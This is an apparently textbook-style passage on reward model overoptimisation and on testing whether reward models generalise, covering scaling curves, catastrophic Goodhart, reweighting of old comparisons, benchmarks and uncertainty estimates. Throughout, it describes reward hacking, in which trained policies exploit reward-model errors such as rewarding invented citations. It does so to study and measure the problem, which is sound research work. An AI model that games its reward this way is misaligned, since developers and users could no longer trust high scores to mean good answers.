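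*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on when a reward function is unhackable, meaning that a policy change which raises it can never lower the true reward. Except in trivial cases, such as a reward that is the same for everything, both functions must rank all policies in the same order. Hardly any learned reward model could meet that standard, so the practical question is how long training on the model's score improves quality before the model's errors start to make outputs worse.

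### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

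The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The formulas below give the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

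| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. It falls to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion draws, so it is hard to lose the whole gain with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

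The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning is probably wrong close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The fall in the gold score is informative about what kind of mistakes the small reward models made. Suppose the score equalled true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting high scores would then also select lucky noise, but quality would still rise:

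expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. This average gain is smaller than the gain in score but never negative, so it cannot explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in training, where a feature such as length still raises the score but is no longer correlated with quality.

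Larger reward models did better in these experiments, with a lower β and a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. This is weak evidence about more capable policies because, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses, only two sizes were tested. That paper also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward further, with a higher score and a worse true result. The rise and fall itself seems robust, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent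 across training methods and model sizes.

The experiment shows how far the small reward models succeeded in extending the gold model's judgements. A real developer must also deal with errors in the human judgements themselves. The gold model's judgements were correct by definition, so the curves don't reflect the effect of annotators who choose answers that only look good. Two reward models of the same family may also share mistakes that a person would not make, and scoring one with the other would not reveal them.

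### How much a given number of comparisons can support

The 2022 experiments did not settle how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

They derive this from a deliberately simple model. Each possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy learns about quality only from comparisons, and only a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt. Then:

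gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing distinguishes the rest. The policy can at most pick the best judged answer that suits the prompt, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the average. If p is 1, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ, which is 9% more. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. In this model, letting the policy move further than ln(pM) gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

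The experiments again used a reward model in place of people, this time one with 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained smaller models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and picked among them by score, using either best-of-n or an idealised version of KL-penalised training. For the smallest model, trained on labels without noise, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Gains therefore do seem to grow very slowly with data.

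The exact form is less certain. For the smallest model, plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and the difference from √ln M was not statistically significant. Plain ln M did slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to distinguish because their curves have almost the same shape over the range tested, where a 500-fold increase in data raises √ln M by only 40%. For the two larger models with noise-free labels, the tests favoured √ln M.

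The theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. This is the main difficulty for a developer who wants to score new outputs. A policy in this theory gains only by returning to answers that someone has already judged. The theory therefore leaves out the reason for having a reward model, which is to extend judgements to new answers. The experiments did involve such extension, since all 8,192 answers to each test prompt were new. The theory thus predicts the shape of the curve but does not describe how real reward models produce it. Aouad and colleagues call the simple selection problem an analogy.

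The peak is also easier to find in an experiment than in practice. The researchers found it by checking the gold score for every number of draws. A developer who sees only her own reward model's score sees it keep rising past the peak, with no sign that the gold score has started to fall. The new law describes the highest gain but not the decline that follows, so it does not replace the 2022 curves beyond the peak. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

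### What a KL penalty can prevent

A limit on KL divergence restricts how common a rare kind of answer can become. The starting model gives the dangerous cough answers one time in 10,000. A policy within 0.1 nats of that model can give them at most 2% of the time, and a policy within 1 nat at most 16%. A limit of 9.2 nats would allow a policy that gives only dangerous answers. A tight limit therefore keeps the average damage small if the reward model never overrates an answer by more than a point or two.

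This protection depends on the size of the largest mistakes. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, so it does not limit C, which concerns the largest single increase. A policy can stay very close to the starting model on average and still write a few answers thousands of times as often as before. This is harmless if the reward model overrates those answers slightly, but not if it gives them enormous scores.

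Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this becomes a problem. They treat the score as true quality plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose a policy raises its average score by 10 points purely by writing overrated answers. It can write many that are moderately overrated or a few that are wildly overrated. The table gives the KL divergence this costs when the chance of an error above t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e^(−t), which is light-tailed:

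| Size of the error | Share of answers needed | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 points | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 points | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to raise the score by a given amount falls towards zero as the policy favours rarer outputs with more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then achieve an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This cannot happen if the errors are light-tailed. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the optimal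 policy rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

That reassuring result depends on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say probably fails in practice. It fails for the dangerous cough answers, whose scores are too high because of how they are written. In that example the errors had a fixed maximum and were as light-tailed as possible, yet a penalty with β at 0.1 did not stop the policy from giving bad answers. Light tails rule out one way the penalty can fail, but they don't guarantee that it will work.

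The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. The larger one's scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed, which means they were light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the starting model and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. These reward models seem safe from this failure, although the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors. A developer can also rule out the failure by capping the score.

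When Gao and colleagues trained policies with the penalty, it did not change how much quality a policy gained at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as if they had stopped earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Such a penalty helps a developer who would otherwise have trained past the peak in quality, but she can't use it to find where the peak is.

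### Reweighting old comparisons

The derivation of the transfer bound also suggests a remedy. If the policy now writes some kinds of answers more often, the developer can retrain the reward model so that old comparisons of those kinds count for more. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss on each old comparison by a weight:

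weight = (probability of answer 1 now / before) × (probability of answer 2 now / before)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original policy to write each of the two answers in an old comparison, that comparison counts nine times. The average weighted loss on old comparisons then equals, in expectation, the average loss on comparisons that the current policy would generate, so estimating this loss requires no new human judgements.

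Reweighting helps when the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Ordinary training finds the best compromise for the starting model's answers, and even unlimited comparisons of those answers would not make it the best compromise for the current policy's answers. Reweighting instead uses the reward model's limited capacity to fit the answers the current policy produces.

Reweighting reduces the effective amount of data. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight and, for typical models, shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times as large, keeping the same bound therefore requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Suppose ten of 10,000 comparisons resemble the policy's current outputs and have a weight of 900, while the rest have a weight of 0.1. By a common measure of effective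 sample size, the reweighted collection is equivalent to about 12 equally weighted comparisons. If annotators judged two of the ten carelessly, the new reward model will learn from those judgements too.

In the experiments, the policy trained for a while, the researchers retrained the reward model with new weights, and the policy continued from there. A reward model with 8 billion parameters again played the part of the annotators. It also judged how often the final policy's answers beat reference answers:

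| Task and starting model | Standard training | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The policies improved in every row, but the weights may not have caused much of the improvement. After each round, the researchers also reset the reference point of the KL penalty from the original policy to the latest one. In a separate test on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the reference point raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with three rounds reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any reweighting, although this test used a single run of each version.

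Raw weights vary so widely that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They used full weights only in a toy problem with a tiny network, where three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum. The language-model results show that the whole procedure works better than standard training when a model does the judging, but they are much weaker evidence for the theory of reweighting, because the comparisons counted almost equally.

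Reweighting also requires the old and new answers to overlap, and none of the answers in the clinicians' 10,000 comparisons has citations. The developer could give more weight to comparisons of the longer or more technical short answers, hoping they resemble the 400-word answer in the ways that matter. But however she weights the comparisons, she can't learn from them whether a clinician minds a reference that doesn't support the text.

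## How generalisation is tested

To find out how well a reward model scores answers with citations, the developer has to test it on judgements it was not trained on. These may be similar to the training data or different from it, and passing on the less similar ones justifies more confidence about new outputs.

### Held-out comparisons and their ceiling

The simplest test measures how accurately the reward model predicts annotators' votes on comparisons that the developer set aside from training. Passing supports only a claim about further votes from the same source. To judge whether the model has passed, the developer needs to know the highest accuracy possible, because no rule can predict every vote when annotators disagree with each other.

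Suppose that on every pair a share q of the annotators prefers the more popular answer. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both prefer it or neither does:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible reward model always picks the more popular answer, so it matches a randomly drawn annotator with probability q. Solving the equation for q gives the ceiling:

best accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

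If two annotators agree 73% of the time, the best possible accuracy at predicting one annotator's choices is about 84%. A reward model that always predicts the majority choice can therefore match an annotator more often than a second annotator does, because annotators sometimes disagree with the majority.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that the annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Two of them still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but the best possible accuracy is now also 73%. Other mixtures give a ceiling between 73% and 84%. An accuracy of 72% could therefore be 1 point below the ceiling or 12 points below it, and the developer can't tell which from the overall rate of agreement. To find out, the developer can have several people judge each pair and measure how divided they are on it.

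### New annotators

A reward model might learn the habits of particular annotators. To check for this with InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new annotators' preferences, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they had learned from. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

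The small loss of 2.8 points is good evidence that the scores also predict the votes of other people OpenAI would have hired and instructed in the same way, but it is no evidence about people who work differently. A reward model trained on four fifths of the hurried annotators of the cough answers would easily pass the same test, because the remaining fifth don't open references either. To learn whether the scores predict clinicians' judgements, the developer has to compare the two.

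### Fixed benchmarks

Public benchmarks usually change the prompts, the answers and the source of the verdicts all at once. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used one, in which each prompt about chat, reasoning or safety comes with a better and a worse answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder. Each of their prompts usually comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not included. The table gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of the more than 100 reward models they tested:

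| Part | Prompts | How the builders identify a right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 475 | Two language models independently call it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Most sampled solutions agree with it, and a person checks | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applies a rubric, and people check | 96.7 |
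| Focus | 495 | It answers the original prompt instead of a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | The builders list several right answers by hand | 81.2 |

The part on ties has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right answers.

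The average is 84.1, and leading models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. But few of the verdicts record which answer people preferred. Malik and colleagues chose this because preferences are subjective. A high score therefore suggests that a reward model can recognise certain kinds of correct answer, and the developer still has to ask whether her clinicians would agree with it. The part on facts is closest to her problem, but two language models could both miss that a reference doesn't support the text.

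Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark from 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena and a separate set of answers that a program can check. The best conventional reward model, Athene-RM-70B, predicted 66.6% of the votes and picked the correct answer in 69% of the checkable pairs. The 66.6% can't be compared directly with the higher scores on RewardBench 2, because visitors often disagree with each other.

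A public benchmark also becomes less informative as developers use it, partly because the highest score among many models may be due to luck. If 100 reward models all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent mistakes on 1,865 prompts, the best would typically score about 77.5%. Developers can also choose training data that raise the score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks were more closely related for their own reward models than for other developers' models, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

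Researchers can also bring a benchmark closer to the training data by using part of it to develop the judge they are testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 cases from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 to develop written guidance for a judging model, then tests the judge on the remaining 1,263. A good result supports the same limited claim as a held-out comparison, since the guidance and the test cases both come from RewardBench 2.

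### One subject at a time

An average can hide a subject in which a reward model is hardly better than a coin toss. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, compared two reward models with human votes in four subjects, leaving out ties. One is a private model that LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model that scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2. With a share p of N pairs predicted correctly, an approximate 95% interval for the true accuracy is:

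p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

| Subject | Pairs | Private model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% (68 to 80) | 57.3% (50 to 64) |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% (82 to 93) | 70.8% (63 to 79) |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% (65 to 78) | 65.5% (59 to 72) |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% (70 to 79) | 59.6% (55 to 65) |

The public model's result for coding is barely distinguishable from guessing. RewardBench 2 could not have revealed this because it has no coding section. The intervals are also wide because the test is small. With 195 pairs, the private model's accuracy could be anywhere from about two thirds to four fifths, and the difference between the models on specialist knowledge could be partly due to chance.

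The comparison favours the private model, whose developer also runs the site that supplied the prompts. The model's coding result supports using it on the coding questions that visitors ask on that site. A company whose programmers work on old banking software would need its own test.

Li and colleagues also used each of the two reward models to rank 18 leading language models by their answers to everyday questions. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer using one reward model would therefore reach quite different conclusions from a developer using the other.

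*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model, describes training a policy on the public reward model's scores, with a penalty for length. During training, the developers tracked reward-model scores on held-out prompts. Rising scores show that the policy has learned to score well on new prompts, but only people or an independent check can show whether the scores are right.

### The same meaning in other words

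Some tests need no new human judgements, because rewording a prompt or an answer without changing its meaning should not change which answer is better. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations, including paraphrase, to RewardBench and checks whether reward models still rank the answers correctly. If a model's ranking changes, one of the two rankings is normally wrong, even if nobody knows which.

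The test depends on the edits leaving the meaning unchanged. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that some of the transformations imitate the noise in everyday text and may not preserve meaning perfectly. If an edit turns "three weeks" into "a few weeks", a clinician, like the reward model, might rate the answer lower.

*RMGAP*, the benchmark of preferences for different styles, words each request in three ways, leaves the four answers unchanged, and checks whether a reward model ranks them in the same order each time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the 24 models at comparing pairs of answers, kept the same order in 58% of cases. Among language models that ranked all four answers at once, one with 7 billion parameters did so in 1.6% of cases and one with 235 billion in 16%. Random rankings would match across all three wordings about 0.2% of the time,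 because four answers have 24 possible orders.

A reward model that fails this test is reacting to something other than meaning. Passing is weaker evidence that a model responds to meaning, because a model that follows the citation rule would also give every rewording of the long answer the same top marks, as long as the references stayed in.

### Searching for disagreement

The developer can write tests for shortcuts she suspects. To find mistakes nobody has thought of, she can search a large pool of answers for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most.

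The accuracy rule and the citation rule illustrate this. Dividing their scores by 2.6 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy rule then gives the long answer 0.15 and answer A 0.46, so A scores higher by 0.31. The citation rule gives the long answer 1 and A 0.46, so the long answer scores higher by 0.54. Because these margins favour opposite answers, they differ by 0.85. The two rules' margins don't differ on pairs of short answers, so the search would put pairs with citations at the top of the list, even though nobody had specified that citations matter. A clinician would then need to judge only those pairs.

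Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied this method to ten public reward models. They took 1,000 prompts from existing test sets, had a language model rewrite them to be more varied and complex, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged these 450 pairs, rather than all 10,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt.

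The resulting ranking differed greatly from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average on RewardBench 2, came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older and larger model, came first with 91.6%.

These percentages measure how often the judge sided with a reward model when that model strongly disagreed with another, so they are not ordinary accuracies. In each disagreement about which answer is better, one of the two models must be wrong, and the average over the ten models is 50%. The judge usually sided against the model that scored 24.9%, but that model could still be right on most ordinary pairs, where the models agree.

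Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust a model is. That is plausible, but the judge's own preferences could also explain part of the result. In three of the five examples they discuss, they fault a reward model for preferring a short answer where the judge preferred a detailed one. All three second-generation Skywork models ranked in the bottom four, which suggests that something in their shared training conflicted with the judge's preferences. If that training taught them not to favour long answers, a judge that prefers thorough ones would score them lower. The main evidence against this explanation is a check on 200 pairs, in which the majority of three language researchers agreed with the judge 94.5% of the time, though people with other backgrounds might agree less.

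Another weakness is that Luo and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores using the highest and lowest, so one extreme score can shrink the differences between all the others and change which cases the search finds. But the ranking stayed largely the same when they repeated the procedure with other prompts and answers.

A reward model that does well in such a search has held up on answers chosen because rival models score them differently. The search cannot find mistakes that all the models share, or mistakes about answers missing from the pool. For example, if ten reward models all give high scores to invented references, the search will not expose that mistake.

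### Requests for different styles

Most benchmarks have one right answer for each prompt, so a reward model can do well by applying the same standard of quality to every prompt. RMGAP tests whether a reward model's scores change when the user wants a different kind of answer. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, varying how formal, concise, technical, objective and well organised they were. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new request that this answer fits better than the other three. In a set of answers explaining armed robbery, a terse, formal answer fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a request for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop.

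Each of the four answers is the right one equally often, so a reward model that ignores the request and always prefers the same answer is right exactly 25% of the time. The best of the 24 models, a language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked the four answers together, was right 49.27% of the time. The best model of the usual kind, with 8 billion parameters, scored 49.16%.

Both models were right on about 70% of individual pairs. If their mistakes about the three rival answers were independent, they would have picked the right answer out of four 34% of the time (0.7³). Their actual accuracy was higher, which suggests that their mistakes are concentrated on certain requests.

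The test measures whether a reward model can follow a preference that the request makes clear. This is useful, since a health service may want plain language for patients and technical language for nurses. It doesn't measure whether the model can predict what different people want when they don't say so, which is the harder problem for a single score. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored requests, and the builders don't know whether the ranking would change if people had written them. They also didn't train policies to see whether a better test result leads to better outputs.

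### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model and a human can agree on every verdict so far and still disagree on the next case because their reasons differ. Generative reward models output written reasons, which researchers can compare with human ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from February 2026, calls the degree of overlap "rationale consistency".

The researchers started from comparisons in HelpSteer3 for which experts had explained their choice. GPT-5 divided each explanation into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven of them. The judge under test gives a verdict and lists five reasons. Another language model then matches its reasons with the experts', using each reason at most once:

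rationale consistency = average share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gives

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The expert preferred the second of two sets, noting that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and that the second failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second set, but it praised the emojis and made none of the expert's four points. OpenAI's larger o3 chose the same set and made three of them. Across the test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match an expert's, was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 language models reached only about 40% rationale consistency.

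The researchers then trained judges with a reward that multiplied the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict, so a judge with good reasons but a wrong verdict received no reward. Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, consistency fell to 21%, and judges relied more on vague praise for the answer they had picked.

Most of this gain did not carry over to a new domain. On creative writing, which other annotators had judged, the same training raised rationale consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it to 16.8%. The former seems to have done more to prevent a decline in the judges' reasoning than to improve it.

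The method also relies on a language model to decide when two reasons match. Two matchers gave nearly identical results, but this doesn't show that people would match the reasons in the same way. The researchers inspected 93 cases by hand, but they were checking how GPT-5 had split up the explanations, not whether the reasons matched. A matcher also supplied part of the training reward, so training rewarded judges for writing whatever the matcher accepted.

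A good test result gives the developer some reason to extend a judge's verdicts to new answers. A judge that rejects an answer because its third reference concerns children will probably detect similar faults in other answers, while one that counts emojis will not. But the reasons a judge lists can be accurate even if they didn't determine its verdict. To check, the developer could replace the faulty reference with a good one and see whether the verdict changes.

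### Judging what the trained policy writes

A reward model's main use is to train a policy, so the most direct test is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the policy's answers. This is expensive, so developers want to know how well a benchmark predicts the result.

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models that were popular or did well on RewardBench to train separate copies of the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. Direct preference optimisation then trained a copy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers from the nine trained copies and a few models without this training, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

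The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, and their shared starting model scored 1178. With a lead of 38 points, the best policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the reward model that later came first in the search for disagreement, so doing well on one demanding test doesn't guarantee that a reward model will succeed in training.

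Accuracy on the benchmark of human votes correlated with the policies' scores at 0.77. Among these reward models, accuracy on RewardBench correlated negatively with those scores. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the policy's score better than its average across categories did, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

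The correlation of 0.77 is encouraging but uncertain. With nine policies, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the policies came from the same site, so the result shows only that predicting what that site's visitors prefer helps to produce policies they like.

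Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n by having 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2. The relationship was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced almost equally good policies. When the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, even a reward model with a top score often failed to improve the policy. Most of these results come from automatic tests, so they are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

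Later work also finds that benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well a reward model works in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench is useful overall, but that a higher score doesn't always lead to a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models with similar results on several benchmarks. The scores they gave rose steadily during both training runs, but only one policy kept improving on independent tests. The other collapsed; it was trained with RRM-32B, the reasoning judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*.

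This is partly because pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, even mistakes about answers the policy never produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Testing on answers closer to the intended use may also help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences of individual users, claims a significantly higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

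Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores the better answer only 0.001 higher. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, yet with β at 0.1 the best policy under the standard objective raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one by only 1%. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and others which found that the outcome of training depends on the spread of the scores as well as their accuracy.

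The developer of the health model should therefore have clinicians compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, and check whether the reward model predicts their choices between pairs of the trained policy's own answers. Suppose the reward model predicts that the trained policy will win 80% of 200 comparisons with the starting model, but the clinicians prefer it in only 90, or 45%. She has found a failure that no test on the old answers could show. If the clinicians prefer it 80% of the time, she has good evidence that the reward model is reliable for this policy on this kind of question, though she would have to test again after further training.

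Human approval of the trained policy is strong evidence only if the judges can find the faults that training may have introduced. The evaluators in Wen's experiment accepted most of the wrong answers that the trained model argued for, and website visitors have no more time to open references than those evaluators had.

### If every test is another finite sample

A sceptic could object that each test only adds another finite set of cases, so Kripke's argument applies to the enlarged set as well.

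Tests can still eliminate rules that a reward model is likely to have learned, provided that a model with a particular fault would probably fail. Suppose a test has 20 pairs, each containing a wrong answer with references and a correct answer without them, and the developer sets the pass mark at 15. A model that follows the citation rule would be right on 30% of such pairs, while one that follows the accuracy rule would be right on 80%. The accurate model then has an 80% chance of passing, and the faulty one has a chance of about one in 23,000. A pass practically rules out the citation rule, which no number of short answers could do.

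Variety helps for a similar reason. A fault that one kind of test misses by chance is less likely to be missed by several kinds that have little in common. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B does well on RewardBench 2 and is the most accurate model on pairs in RMGAP, yet its accuracy at predicting human votes about code is close to chance. More questions like those in RewardBench 2 would not have revealed this. But ten benchmarks whose verdicts come from similar language models provide much less variety than their number suggests, because they may all miss the same faults.

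Tests can't establish that the chosen judges are the right ones, since every test assumes that some verdict is correct. They also can't cover features that no answer has yet. The clinicians can check today how the reward model handles citations, but if the policy later learns to begin every answer with a comforting sentence about how common coughs are, the tests the reward model has already passed won't show whether it overrates that sentence.

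## Uncertainty estimates and fresh human judgements

An ordinary reward model returns a score for every answer, however unfamiliar. A more careful system would extend past judgements only where there was reason to, and would otherwise withhold the score or ask a person to judge the answer. To do that, it would need a way to detect unfamiliar answers, which the score alone does not provide.

### Divided opinion and missing evidence

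Suppose the reward model gives a 50% probability that one answer is preferred to the other in each of two comparisons. The first compares two short answers about coughs that differ only in tone. Clinicians have judged hundreds of such pairs and split evenly. The second compares two 400-word answers, one with five references and one with three. Nobody has judged anything like them, and their scores happen to be equal.

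The uncertainty in the first comparison is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from disagreement between people, and another hundred votes would confirm the split. In the second, the uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from a lack of relevant evidence, so a few votes might move the probability to 95%. The Bradley-Terry probability is 50% in both cases because it depends only on the difference between two scores. A probability far from 50% doesn't show that there is relevant evidence either, since the formula gave 80% for the long answer over answer A without any votes on citations.

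To separate the two kinds, the developer needs several reward models that all fit the comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, sets out the standard decomposition. If p is the probability that a model gives to a vote for the first answer, then:

total variance of a vote = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

If three models all give 50%, the total is 0.25, all of it from the second term. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average and the total are the same, but 0.11 of the total comes from the first term, which measures how much the models differ. That term would shrink if clinicians judged more pairs of this kind.

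The second term is only the models' estimate of how divided people are. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures human disagreement directly, by collecting several annotations of the same case. The developer could do the same by sending some pairs to five clinicians instead of one. If the clinicians disagree, she will have to decide whose view should count, even if she collects more data.

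### Three scores instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Its members may start from different random settings or be trained on different random samples of the comparisons. Developers hope that the members' scores will agree where the comparisons determine the score and differ where they don't. A cautious developer can then use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

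Suppose three reward models score the familiar answer A and the unfamiliar long answer:

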